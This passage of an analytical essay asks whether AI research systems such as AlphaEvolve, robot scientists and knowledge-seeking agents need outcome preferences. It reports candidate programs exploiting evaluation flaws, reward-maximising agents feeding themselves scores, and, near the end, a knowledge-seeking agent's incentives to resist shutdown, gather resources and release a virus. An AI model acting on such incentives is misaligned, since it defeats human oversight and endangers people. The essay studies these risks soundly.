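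Novikov and colleagues tried this on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, a paper from August 2026, gives an especially clear example of a ranking rule. The score is an upper limit on omega, a number that measures how fast the work of multiplying two square tables of numbers grows with their size. A lower limit ranks as a better result, and a separate calculation in exact arithmetic then certifies that the limit is true.

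*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaEvolve's variations as intelligent changes that draw on earlier programs and the user's advice. But variety for its own sake still helps. Some runs that used only the strongest language models did worse than runs that sometimes used cheaper ones, perhaps because a weaker model suggests different approaches, even if most are poor. Georgiev and colleagues also found that the system sometimes struggles unless the score improves smoothly, so that small gains can lead to larger ones. The machine that flips one bit at a time likewise depends on its count of correct bits rising in small steps.

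AlphaEvolve cannot change the evaluation function, but its programs can exploit flaws in it. Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, report that some candidates got undeserved high scores by returning an unexpected type of data. This can happen without any part of the system wanting a high score, because selection keeps whatever scores well, including programs that exploit a mistake. For a similar reason, *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), which applies AlphaEvolve to a problem in geometry, cautions that a result's meaning depends on the test cases, penalties, tie-breakers and stopping rule behind the score.

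Bäuerle and colleagues also followed 11 mathematicians through more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. As Khosrowi would expect, the mathematicians kept revising what they asked for as they saw the results. They could do this by rewriting the function and running the system again.

### Training a model to have taste

An evaluation function works for problems that a computer can grade. Nobody knows how to write one for most research ideas, and researchers rely on what they call taste, which can mean judging what deserves attention or spotting flaws in an experiment. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) had language models attempt four machine learning projects with little human help. Three failed, and one led to a paper that a conference for AI-written research accepted. Trehan and Chopra list weak scientific taste among the recurring faults, mainly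 meaning that the models missed flaws in experimental design. In one project, the models didn't notice that their hypothesis was too simple to support any conclusion, and they ran the experiment with only one random starting point. Those are lapses in epistemic standards or competence rather than bad choices about what deserves attention. The sample is small, and the models date from 2025.

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, use "taste" to mean the judgment of what to read, which problems to pursue and which methods to try, a meaning closer to a research priority. They compared more than 90,000 proposals from six language models with the work of human research communities. The models reached about 18% of the human level at matching the communities' ideas. They often chose the same tasks and general methods as the communities, but rarely the same concrete approaches. Disagreeing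 with a community isn't necessarily bad taste, since the community may have missed something. But when experts rated proposals without knowing their source, the AI proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst.

Some researchers now try to train taste directly. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) made about 720,000 pairs of papers from a set of 2.1 million. The papers in each pair came from the same field and period, but one had many more citations than the other. They trained a model, Scientific Judge, to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts. The most accurate version chose correctly for 83% of pairs published after the training period. It also did well at predicting which of two conference submissions reviewers scored higher.

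A second model, Scientific Thinker, was trained to propose ideas using a smaller version of the judge. The Thinker reads a paper and suggests several follow-up projects. The judge compares each suggestion with all the others, and the suggestion's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. After training, three other language models preferred the Thinker's ideas to the untrained model's in 81.5% of cases. Nobody has carried out the ideas to see whether they work.

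Tong and colleagues chose expected citations as the ranking rule here, and thousands of researchers shaped what it favors by deciding what to cite. Citations reflect how interesting and useful a paper is to other scientists more than whether it is true, because a paper can be cited for being wrong. Tong and colleagues concede that citations are an imperfect signal and that some important papers get few at first. Other measures need similar choices. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026), for example, scores papers on seven dimensions and combines the scores with the same weights in mathematics, medicine and finance, although a good idea in mathematics need not resemble one in medicine.

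Training of this kind builds the ranking into the system. An AlphaEvolve user can replace the evaluation function and get a search for something else, but the Thinker keeps proposing citable ideas after its developers remove the judge, much as the machine from the first section makes simple guesses because training rewarded them. The Thinker therefore has something like a research priority of its own, at least in the sense of a settled tendency to propose some ideas before others. This tendency isn't evidence that it prefers a world in which people cite its ideas. The reward depended on how the judge compared pieces of text. Nobody published the ideas and waited for citations, so training never rewarded the Thinker for causing people to cite them.

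## Deciding what to think about next

BACON reached Kepler's third law in three steps, using rules its programmers had written for each one. Kepler spent years on the problem. A hard conjecture usually takes many steps. Somebody tries an idea, works out a special case, gets stuck, and goes back to something they had dropped. Time spent on one step is unavailable for others, so a thinker has to rank possible next thoughts as well as questions and finished hypotheses. Some researchers argue that no mind can rank them without wanting something.

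### How thoughts compete

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain as a guide to future AI, has worked out the argument in detail. In his model, a thought generator, roughly the cortex, produces a thought. Perhaps hundreds or thousands of small predictors then forecast what it will lead to. If the thought is "I'm going to eat candy right now", one of them predicts a sweet taste. Circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem, mostly inborn, combine these forecasts with signals such as hunger and pain, and give the thought a valence, an overall rating of good or bad. The brain keeps a thought rated good, which can then guide action or call up further thoughts, but it drops one rated bad, and the generator produces another.

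In this model, what a person wants only partly determines what they think. Someone who would love to see a cat on the desk can't decide to see one, because learning from the senses limits what the generator can produce. Within those limits, a person can still recall a memory, work on a problem or daydream, and Byrnes thinks learning from reward determines which they do.

Byrnes accepts that brains compare some options side by side, but he holds that they have to consider whole thoughts one at a time. Thinking about going to the café involves activity across much of the cortex, and thinking about the gym needs the same neurons in a different pattern, so a brain has to think of one, then the other, and keep whichever rates higher. He gives the example of a fish swimming home to its cave that comes to a fork in the kelp and briefly thinks of going to the reef instead. If that thought rates worse,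 the earlier one returns and the fish continues home. Recordings from rats' brains suggest that rats do something similar at a fork in a maze.

A computer doesn't have this limit. It can store two candidate thoughts separately and compare them, as Co-Scientist does with hypotheses in its tournament. But it still can't follow up every thought, so the argument doesn't depend on the sequence.

Byrnes once liked the idea of an AI that learned only by prediction, with no reward. He became less enthusiastic partly because some predictions make themselves true. A learner can normally tell a good model from a bad one by checking its predictions, but "I will move my arm" is accurate whenever the arm then moves. Similarly, "I will split this problem into cases" is accurate if the thinker then does it, whether or not it was sensible. So a system can't learn how to think just by predicting its own next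 thought accurately. Byrnes expects that a system without reward could give answers that come to it immediately, but would struggle to learn when to break a problem down, brainstorm or give up. He adds that it may be possible to manage without rewards.

This is the most persuasive part of his case, but it leaves open what should be rewarded. Something has to score thoughts by what they lead to, but it could simply reward those that lead to a correct answer.

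### Intelligence and goals

In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, makes the broader claim that having a goal is "the essence of intelligence". He likes the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Patel suggests that language models do have a goal, which is to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Sutton replies that this isn't a substantive goal, because predicting a token doesn't influence it.

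By this definition, a system that only predicts isn't intelligent, however good its conjectures are. This follows from how the word is defined, so it doesn't show that such a system couldn't produce the conjectures. A commenter in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* adds that the goals needn't be the system's own, since a servant can intelligently pursue someone else's.

Sutton also defines goals broadly. In a 2016 essay, which Matuschak summarises in *Rich Sutton*, he proposed that a system has a goal when seeing it as having one helps an observer understand its behaviour. He tells Patel that the reward can be anything, such as winning at chess or, for a squirrel, getting nuts, and he thinks that part of it should be for understanding the environment better. A reward for understanding is close to an epistemic standard. But an agent that can act to earn it might come to prefer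 a world that is easier to study, which would be an outcome preference.

In a 2021 exchange with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, argued that many hard problems are searches for something that will lead to a high-scoring result. Mathematicians look for smaller theorems that will help to prove a larger one, and somebody making a stone axe looks for the blows that will give it an edge. Yudkowsky thinks that a general skill at one such search is close to skill at others, including the search for ways to gain power. He compares this to driving, where nobody could build a system that drives red cars very well but can't drive blue ones at all. He says science also requires hypotheses about the real world and plans for experiments, which brings the search closer to planning in the world.

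Ngo replied that people pursue goals because of emotions and rewards that evolution built into them. Evolution did very little to make human brains good at science, and much more to make them good at things like taking over a tribe. He therefore expected that training could produce a system excellent at science before it was any good at seeking power. For example, it might lose track of an aim after a few days because nothing in its training had required a longer memory.

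Yudkowsky conceded that his view of intelligence didn't rule out a superhuman theorem prover without agency, as long as an outer program directed its search. He also allowed that an AI might be less dangerous if it did science only on observations it had no part in causing. He was mostly concerned with what ordinary training would produce first, not with what is possible in principle. His case therefore supports the weaker claim that it's hard, rather than impossible, to build a system that makes conjectures without having preferences about outcomes.

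Another AI safety researcher began a project on science models in November 2022 with a similar expectation. They thought that an AI able to write hypotheses, choose among them, design experiments and evaluate the results would be goal-directed and aware of its own situation, because science is so hard. But following a recipe also takes continuity and robustness, and the researcher could not explain why science should produce agency if cooking didn't. They eventually gave up the idea that science is special in this way. However, long tasks of any kind might still produce goals, and the researcher also came to think that an AI's scientific output could be dangerous enough even if the AI had no goals.

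### Hawkins's map

The computer engineer and neuroscientist Jeff Hawkins takes nearly the opposite view in his book *A Thousand Brains*. He thinks the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, learns a model of the world, which he compares to a map. A map can help someone reach a place, but it has no goals. In his example, older parts of the brain signal hunger, and the neocortex supplies two routes to food, one along a river and the other across a field where tigers live. The older parts associate tigers with danger and reject the second route. Hawkins concludes that intelligent machines will have motivations only if their designers deliberately add them.

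Byrnes agrees that goals are separate from intelligence, but replies that a map is no use until something evaluates the routes, and that nobody knows how to design the evaluator. In Hawkins's example of robots building a colony on Mars, suppose a robot needs an oxygen machine, the machine needs a gear, and the gear needs a lubricant that the robot doesn't have. As the robot considers ways to get one, the evaluator has to give promising ideas higher scores. But an evaluator simple enough for people to write would have no concept of a lubricant. It would have to learn by working backwards: the colony is good, so a machine that helps to build it is good, and so on down to the lubricant. Byrnes points out that this can go wrong if the designers give the evaluator the wrong aim, or if the scores it learns for intermediate steps drift away from its aim.

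A colony on Mars is an outcome in the world, so this judge needs a preference about outcomes or something that serves the same function. If the robot's job were to say whether a certain alloy melts below 500 degrees, the judge could start from "a correct answer is good" and work back in the same way to useful calculations. Byrnes shows that a map needs a judge, but the judge's aim depends on the robot's job. One reader suggested that the judge could be a neural network trained to recognise patterns, with no motivations of its own. Byrnes was open to this but didn't know how to train one.

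Hawkins proposes to build more than a map. A post in *How Does the Hierarchical Reasoning Model Fit into the TBP?*, apparently by him, lists manipulating the world to achieve goals among the abilities of his Thousand Brains AI.

### The value of a computation

In 1991 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald published a formal account of how a system could judge its own thoughts. A step of reasoning is worth the expected improvement in the final decision minus the cost of the step:

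Value(step) = expected score after the step − expected score now − cost of the step

"Expected score now" is the expected score of the decision the system would make if it stopped thinking. "Expected score after the step" is an average over everything the step might reveal. The system takes the step with the highest value and stops when no step has a value above zero.

The decision can be one that changes nothing, such as what probability to give that some large number is prime. Suppose the system's penalty is the square of the difference between its answer and the truth, counting "prime" as 1 and "not prime" as 0. It starts at 0.5, so without further thought its penalty will be 0.25 whether or not the number is prime. A quick check would move the probability to 0.8 or 0.2, with equal chances. A full calculation would settle the question but take ten times as long.

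| Step | Expected penalty afterwards | Improvement | Cost | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Full calculation | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The system does the quick check. After that, the full calculation would raise the expected score by only 0.16 but incur a penalty of 0.20, so the system stops and answers 0.8 or 0.2.

Nothing here favours a world in which the number is prime, since the penalty for a wrong answer is the same whether it is prime or not. The formula does need an objective, here accuracy, which is an epistemic standard. It also needs an exchange rate between accuracy and time. That rate depends on what else the computer could be doing, so it reflects a research priority. A designer can supply both the objective and the rate. The example is unusually simple because no answer can change whether a number is prime. A published forecast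 of a share price, however, can move the price, so a system scored for accuracy might do better by making its forecasts come true.

Judging one step at a time works badly for hard conjectures, where the first forty steps of a proof may not improve the answer at all. Sutton describes the usual solution in reinforcement learning. A chess program learns to predict whether it will win, and when taking a piece raises the prediction, the rise immediately reinforces the move. Specialists call the part that makes these predictions a value function, but it forecasts the score, and the score can be for anything. A theorem prover could similarly learn that a certain lemma makes a proof more likely. This also deals with Byrnes's self-fulfilling thoughts, because the system would judge "I will split this problem into cases" by how much it helps with the final answer.

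Estimating the value of a step takes time too, and so does deciding whether the estimate is worth making, so at some point a real system has to rely on a habit or a fixed rule that its training or its designer provides.

### What reward adds to a pretrained model

Language models offer a partial test of whether a system must learn from reward to reason through hard problems. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, without rewarding it for solving anything. Developers then often use reinforcement learning (RL) on problems with checkable answers, which makes the model more likely to use the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers. If learning from reward is necessary, a model with only pretraining should fail at problems that the RL model solves.

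Researchers usually compare a pretrained model with an RL model by giving each k tries at a problem and counting the problem as solved if any try succeeds. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) describes an influential 2025 result by Yue and colleagues, who found that the pretrained model eventually overtakes the RL model as k grows. This suggests that RL mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already find.

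In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of the improvement. They tested a small model, with 4 billion parameters, on 120 problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. With one try per problem, the pretrained model solved 10.0% and the RL version 19.3%. With 256 tries, they solved nearly the same share, 61.6% and 61.4%.

They then had the pretrained model write the solutions, but used the RL model's token wherever the two models' top choices differed, which was at about 4% of positions. This raised one-try success to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the improvement from RL. Making the pretrained model start with "Alright", as the RL model did, recovered 35%. The RL model also tended to stop and check its work, which seems to help when it happens in the right places. Imitating this by inserting "Wait" according to a fixed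 rule cut success to 4.5%.

In a sample of successful solutions, about three-quarters of these few replaced tokens were ordinary changes of wording. Some do look like decisions about what to think about next, as when the RL model wrote "Wait" after adding up a total and then checked for double counting.

There are two reasons not to conclude that reward is dispensable. First, the pretrained model learned from text written by people who had goals when they chose what to think about, and it may have picked up their habits by imitation. Second, 256 tries are useful only if somebody can recognise the right answer among them. Zhang and colleagues had an answer key, but a scientist with a new conjecture has none.

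RL sometimes also extends what a model can solve. *AuXSpec* (2026) tested models that write precise specifications of what a program should do. With up to 256 tries, the RL model solved 96.3% of the problems and its starting model solved 85.7%. The RL model solved 33 problems that the starting model didn't, and missed one that the starting model solved. The starting model had already been trained on examples after pretraining, so the study didn't compare the RL model with one that had only been pretrained.

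A model can't learn from reward on a problem that it never solves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives this as the reason standard RL has trouble going beyond the pretrained model. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL can still build new lines of reasoning by improving the simpler skills that make them up. If a proof takes 20 steps and a model has a 50% chance of getting each one right, it will complete the proof about once in a million tries. In practice it won't find the proof, even though it can already do each step. If training raises the chance at each step to 90%, the model will succeed about 12% of the time.

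So Byrnes is probably right that reward matters a lot for long problems. But these experiments rewarded correct work on mathematics and program specifications, so they give no reason to think that what helped was a preference about the world.

### Do AI agents try to refute their own hypotheses?

Popper's method includes a rule for what to think about next, which is to look for a way the current conjecture could be wrong. In *FALSIFYBENCH*, Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026) used a version of the 2-4-6 task with words instead of numbers to test whether language models do this. The model might see "pocketed bat, skimmer, tarsius glis" when the hidden rule is "animals". It states a hypothesis and proposes three more items, and a second copy of the model checks whether they fit the rule. The examples come from a narrower category, such as vertebrates, so the first guess is usually too narrow,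 and only items outside the guess can show that it is wrong.

Twelve models played 100 games each, with up to 20 turns per game. The best reasoning model, GPT-5.2-Chat, found the rule in 75% of games, and the best model without reasoning training found it in 41%. The models without reasoning training chose items that fit their own hypothesis in 66% to 82% of tests, compared with 24% to 39% for three of the stronger reasoning models. Across all twelve, models that chose such items more often tended to find the rule less often. But reasoning training wasn't enough by itself, since two small reasoning models had the lowest success rates, 12% and 21%.

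Agents that carry out longer research tasks have done poorly. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) studied more than 25,000 runs in eight areas of science, with tasks such as identifying the ions in a solution or working out a hidden circuit. In 68% of the runs, agents ignored evidence they had gathered, and in 71% they never updated a belief. They revised a belief because of a refutation in only 26%. These figures need some caution. An agent whose first belief is right has nothing to revise, and some of the tasks mainly required following a procedure. The study tested GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are all now old, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did the labelling.

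Bisht and colleagues rely on this study when they argue that agents don't reliably work out what the evidence would look like if they were wrong. Two of them also worked on the study, so their paper isn't independent support. They point out that people need training to acquire the habit too.

Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, found a similar weakness in newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5. They ran eight combinations of model and supporting software on 100 tasks based on published research. The agents often failed to check their output against their findings, or to revise it when the findings didn't support it. An AI judge labelled most of these runs, but it agreed fairly well with human experts on a sample of 50.

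The difficulty may lie in choosing experiments rather than in updating beliefs. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that modern reasoning models can calculate posteriors exactly when given a well-defined problem. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports that they often cannot identify which experiment would separate their hypothesis from its rivals.

Agents can also accept a finding on too little evidence. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) gave four agents financial data and asked whether investment returns were predictable. Their false positive rates were high and differed from model to model. Each agent chose which forecasting methods to try and how much evidence was enough. The paper suggests having the agent document its search and then applying a test the researcher has specified.

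Designers can also build attempts at refutation into the supporting software. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026) built a protocol that makes stating a hypothesis, testing it, recording the evidence and revising the belief separate, visible steps. On problems in materials science, agents using the protocol completed the whole cycle, and more capable models made fuller use of it. Ríos-García and colleagues had found that the supporting software made very little difference, but they compared only two general-purpose designs, neither of which required these steps. Takahara and Mizoguchi supplied the rule that beliefs must be tested and revised, so the agent doesn't need to want to be proved wrong.

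## Deducing predictions and choosing tests

A hypothesis can be tested only after someone works out what it predicts. If H3, the hypothesis that any rising numbers fit Wason's rule, is true, then the answer to 1-2-9 must be "yes", because those numbers rise. A program can check this inference by comparing each step with a list of permitted steps. Philosophers dispute whether following such a list already involves a norm. But it doesn't involve a preference about the answer, because the program would accept the same inference if H3 were false.

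Choosing what to deduce is harder, because every hypothesis has infinitely many consequences. H3 implies that the answer is "yes" for 1-2-9, 1-2-10, 1-2-11 and so on. It also implies that either the answer for 1-2-9 is "yes" or it is raining in Paris. A program could derive consequences in order of length, but it would spend nearly all its time on useless ones, so it needs a rule for selecting which consequences to derive.

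Designers often build this rule into the vocabulary a system reasons with. Gower, Korovin and colleagues (2024), in *The Use of AI-Robotic Systems for Scientific Discovery*, describe Genesis, a robot scientist they are building in Sweden to study yeast. It deduces predictions with iProver, a program that proves theorems. Its theory has only five kinds of basic statement, including "gene X is expressed" and "compound X is present in compartment Y", so iProver can derive facts that a laboratory can check, such as which compounds a cell produces. Gower and colleagues think that an earlier robot, Adam, made discoveries partly because its theory left out many facts about yeast, so the theory led only to hypotheses that Adam's equipment could test.

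A valid deduction guarantees a true conclusion only if the premises are true. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2025), in *Boolean matrix logic programming for active learning of gene functions*, built a system that deduces whether the bacterium *E. coli* will still grow normally after losing a gene. It starts from a published model with 1,515 genes and 2,719 chemical reactions. It makes 100 predictions in about a fifth of a second, while an ordinary logic programming language takes 38 seconds. The predictions matched real experiments 88.7% of the time. The model contains errors and the system treats growth as all or nothing, so the mismatches needn't be faults in the deduction.

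### What a failed prediction refutes

A hypothesis seldom implies an observation by itself. It needs help from other assumptions (A1, A2 and so on) about the equipment, the materials and the rest of the theory. A refutation therefore goes like this:

1. If H, A1 and A2 are all true, O will occur.
2. O does not occur.
3. So at least one of H, A1 and A2 is false.

This can happen in seven ways, since any one of the three, any two, or all of them could be false. Logic doesn't determine which, and this is known as the Duhem-Quine problem. The French physicist Pierre Duhem described it in 1906 for experiments in physics, and the American philosopher W. V. Quine extended it to knowledge in general in 1951.

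Calculations from Newton's theory of gravitation and the known planets gave the wrong orbit for Uranus. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory, dropped the assumption that astronomers knew all the planets, and calculated where another one should be. In 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune close to that spot. The predicted orbit for Mercury was slightly wrong too, so Le Verrier proposed a planet even closer to the sun, but no such planet exists. This time the error was in Newton's theory, and Einstein's theory accounts for the orbit.

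Adam's work raised the same problem. Ross King's group at Aberystwyth University in Wales brought the robot into service at the end of 2005, as Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues (2010) report in *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*. Adam looked for the yeast genes that code for certain enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions. If a gene codes for an enzyme, yeast without the gene should grow badly unless someone adds the substance that the enzyme helps to make. If the yeast grows well anyway, the hypothesis may be false, or a second gene may code for the same enzyme. The second explanation is plausible because Adam found three different genes for one of the enzymes.

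Designers can decide in advance which assumptions a failed prediction may count against. In *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design* (2017), Sverchkov and Craven call background knowledge "hard" if it stays fixed whatever the experiments show, and "soft" if evidence can outweigh it. Adam's model of yeast chemistry was hard knowledge. Another group, which mapped how yeast genes and proteins regulate each other, used soft knowledge, so an interaction listed in a database could be left out of the final map if no experiment supported it. The choice depended on how far the designers trusted their sources. Biologists had studied the chemistry in Adam's model thoroughly, whereas the interaction databases contained many doubtful entries.

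A wrong background assumption can also make a false hypothesis look true. Adam predicted that the gene YIL033C codes for an enzyme called glutaminase, and the results of experiments with 11 nutrients matched this prediction. But the gene also helps control metabolism through another protein, a kinase, which could explain the same results. Adam couldn't consider this explanation because its model contained no kinase controls. Sparkes and colleagues consider the conclusion a mistake, although they say the gene may do both jobs.

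A system that learns from failed predictions needs a rule for assigning blame among its assumptions. A scientist who blames the equipment because she would hate to lose her theory is acting on an outcome preference. A machine can instead divide the blame according to how probable each assumption was beforehand, or test a doubtful assumption separately. For example, if a second gene might be compensating for the loss of the first, the machine can delete both.

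### Expected information gain

A machine with time for only a few tests has to compare them before it knows the results. The usual method starts by measuring its uncertainty as entropy:

H = −Σ p × log₂(p)

H here stands for entropy, not a hypothesis. The sum runs over all the hypotheses, and p is the probability of each. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. Four equally probable hypotheses have an entropy of 2 bits, because two well-chosen yes-or-no questions can identify any one of them. If the machine is certain of one hypothesis, the entropy is 0.

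The expected information gain (EIG) of a test is the amount by which the test should reduce entropy on average:

EIG(test) = H(hypotheses) − expected H(hypotheses after the result)

The machine described earlier has four candidates for the rule behind 2-4-6, each with a probability of 1/4. H1 is even numbers rising by two, H2 is any numbers rising by two, H3 is any rising numbers and H4 is any three numbers. All four predict a "yes" for 8-10-12, so this test leaves the entropy unchanged at 2 bits.

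For 1-3-5, only H1 predicts a "no". That answer has a 1/4 chance and would leave H1 alone, with an entropy of 0. A "yes" has a 3/4 chance and would leave three equally probable hypotheses, with an entropy of 1.58 bits. The average entropy after the test is 3/4 × 1.58 = 1.19 bits, so the test gains 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits. The triple 1-2-9 gains more. H1 and H2 predict a "no" and H3 and H4 predict a "yes", so either answer leaves two hypotheses and 1 bit of uncertainty, a gain of 2 − 1 = 1 bit.

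Now suppose the user only wants to know whether the order of the numbers matters. Order matters under every hypothesis except H4, so the entropy of this question starts at only 0.81 bits. Trying 3-2-1 settles the question and gains all 0.81 bits, because only H4 predicts a "yes". With 1-2-9, a "no" rules out H4 and settles the question, but a "yes" leaves H3 and H4 equally probable, with 1 bit of uncertainty. The two answers are equally likely, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits and the gain is only 0.31.

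| Test | H1 | H2 | H3 | H4 | Gain for "What is the rule?" | Gain for "Does order matter?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-10-12 | yes | yes | yes | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 1-3-5 | no | yes | yes | yes | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| 1-2-9 | no | no | yes | yes | 1 | 0.31 |
| 3-2-1 | no | no | no | yes | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The best test is 1-2-9 for the first question and 3-2-1 for the second, even though both users care only about the truth and start from the same priors (unequal priors would also change the figures). A machine has to maximise information about something in particular, and choosing what that is sets a research priority. In this case the user sets it by asking the question.

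The table also shows that looking for refutations, as Popper advised, doesn't always mean choosing triples that clash with one's own hypothesis. For a student who suspects H3 but hasn't ruled out the other hypotheses, 1-2-9 is still the best of the four tests for finding the rule, even though it fits H3.

Sverchkov and Craven found that most methods for choosing experiments on biological networks use entropy or something close to it. An alternative is to choose the experiment for which the predictions of two of the best-fitting models differ most. In tests on models of two human signalling systems, that rule did better than entropy. So designers who care only about truth still have to choose a measure, but they can do so by testing which one leads to the right model in fewer experiments.

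They also have to decide how many tests to plan at once. Testing either of the triples 1-2-9 and 1-2-10 gains 1 bit, but testing both gains no more, because each candidate gives the same answer for the two. Biologists often run several experiments in parallel, and one group found in simulations that choosing the set as a whole was much more efficient than picking the experiments with the highest individual scores.

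### How Adam chose its experiments

Some experiments cost far more than others. According to Sverchkov and Craven, Adam therefore chose the experiment that would minimise the expected total cost (EC) of getting down to one hypothesis:

EC = cost of the test + P(yes) × EC after a "yes" + P(no) × EC after a "no"

When only one hypothesis is left, EC is zero. Prices can make the most informative test a bad one to start with, even if the question stays the same. Suppose that the 2-4-6 machine can use only three triples: 1-3-5 and 3-2-1, which cost £1 each, and 1-2-9, which is the most informative but costs £10. If the machine starts with 1-2-9, it always spends £11, because one of the £1 tests will then leave only one hypothesis. If it starts with 1-3-5, it has a 1/4 chance of finishing at once. Otherwise it tries 3-2-1, and it needs 1-2-9 only if H2 and H3 are both left, which happens half the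 time. The average cost is £1 + 3/4 × £1 + 1/2 × £10 = £6.75.

Nobody can calculate this exactly for a real problem, because there are too many possible sequences of experiments and results. Adam approximated it by estimating from the entropy how many more experiments would be needed after each result, and multiplying this number by the average price of an experiment.

The best evidence for the rule comes from an earlier robot that the same group built. In *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist*, King, Whelan and colleagues (2004) had it rediscover what certain yeast genes do in a pathway that biologists already understood. Choosing experiments by the rule cost a third as much as always choosing the cheapest one available, and a hundredth as much as choosing at random. Graduate students in biology and computer science did about as well as the robot.

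According to Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments*, the robot had eight strains of yeast, each missing one gene, and nine nutrients that it could add singly or in pairs, which makes 360 possible experiments. Running them all would have taken more than 180 days, so the team allowed five rounds, or about ten days. The most expensive nutrient cost more than 900 times as much as the cheapest, which probably explains much of the hundredfold difference from random choice. Choosing the cheapest experiment first avoids high costs, but it can waste rounds on experiments for which all the remaining hypotheses predict the same result.

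Even with a good selection rule, the robot could run only the tests its laboratory was stocked for, so the people who stocked it had already determined which hypotheses the robot could tell apart. For five of the eight genes, more than one enzyme remained on the list at the end because the nutrients that might have distinguished between them weren't available.

Adam went on to test 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and confirmed 12 of the hypotheses. Biologists checked three of its conclusions by hand and found published evidence for six more. These discoveries are better evidence for the robot as a whole, including its model of yeast and its method of guessing genes, than for its way of choosing experiments.

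The system that Ai and colleagues built for *E. coli* uses a similar rule on a much larger model. They hid a gene's function and had the system recover it, which took 3 experiments, compared with 25 for random choice. When prices were taken into account, the system spent £3.80 on nutrients, compared with £38 for random choice. In a harder task involving two genes that do the same job, the system often succeeded within 20 experiments, while random choice failed even with 64. All these experiments were simulated using the published model, so the system was not tested on faulty measurements.

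People supplied the values in both systems by posing the question, listing the possible experiments and deciding what would count against an experiment. King's group counted the price of materials. A group in a hurry would have counted days, and might have run the experiments in a different order. If the experiments involved patients instead of yeast, harm to them would also have to count, and someone would have to decide how much risk a bit of information is worth. As with the choice of question, the robot doesn't have to make these decisions itself.

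The system doesn't have to learn its rule for choosing tests from rewards either. Its designers can fix the rule beforehand, as they can in active learning, where a program chooses which data to collect next. Gower and colleagues think active learning fits robot scientists better than reinforcement learning does, mostly for practical reasons. Experiments are too slow and expensive to provide as many rewards as reinforcement learning usually needs, and it would be very hard to write a single reward that captures everything scientists look for in a theory.

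### Agents that seek only information

Adam's question and list of experiments came from other people. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, the AI researcher Laurent Orseau defined an idealised agent that starts with neither and aims only to explore its world as well as possible. He places it halfway between Solomonoff's method of prediction, which favours shorter programs, and AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses such predictions to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. The knowledge-seeking agent plans as AIXI does, but its utility is information instead of reward.

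An agent that ranks possible tests by how many bits of information they would yield still has a research priority, even though nobody seems to need to set one. It gives a bit about the grass in Hyde Park the same weight as a bit about malaria. *AIXIjs* (2017), which presents a software demonstration of such agents, describes knowledge as an objective quantity once somebody has chosen a prior and a range of possible worlds.

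The first version treated anything unpredictable as information, so it might watch the static on a detuned television forever. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, call this kind of agent entropy-seeking and distinguish it from an information-seeking agent, which maximises expected information gain. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, but if every hypothesis agrees that the coin is fair, seeing the result doesn't change the probability of any of them, so the information gain is zero. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, by Orseau and two colleagues, defines a later agent that is information-seeking and ignores such noise. No computer could run either agent exactly. Leike and Hutter proved that if the agent plans only a limited time ahead, a program given more and more computing time will eventually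 reach a nearly ideal plan, but nobody can tell when it has done so.

Orseau thinks knowledge-seeking agents have an advantage over agents that pursue reward. Ring and Orseau studied agents that can tamper with their own inputs. An agent that maximises reward might feed itself high scores. In an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau explains that a knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing from tampering, because it already knows whatever it would put into its inputs.

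The agent still prefers some outcomes in the world to others. Orseau points out that it gives no value to jumping into a trap where every observation would be the same whatever it did. It could predict perfectly there but would have nothing left to learn. He also explains that an agent of this general type can foresee that a falling anvil would destroy its sensors and cut off its information. A knowledge-seeking agent therefore has a reason to get out of the way.

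By the same logic, it has a reason to stop people from switching it off, and to acquire better instruments and more electricity. It might also learn a great deal by releasing a new virus to see how far it spreads, and its utility function doesn't penalize that. Judging beliefs by the evidence is a purely epistemic aim, but trying to bring about a future in which one gets more evidence is an outcome preference.

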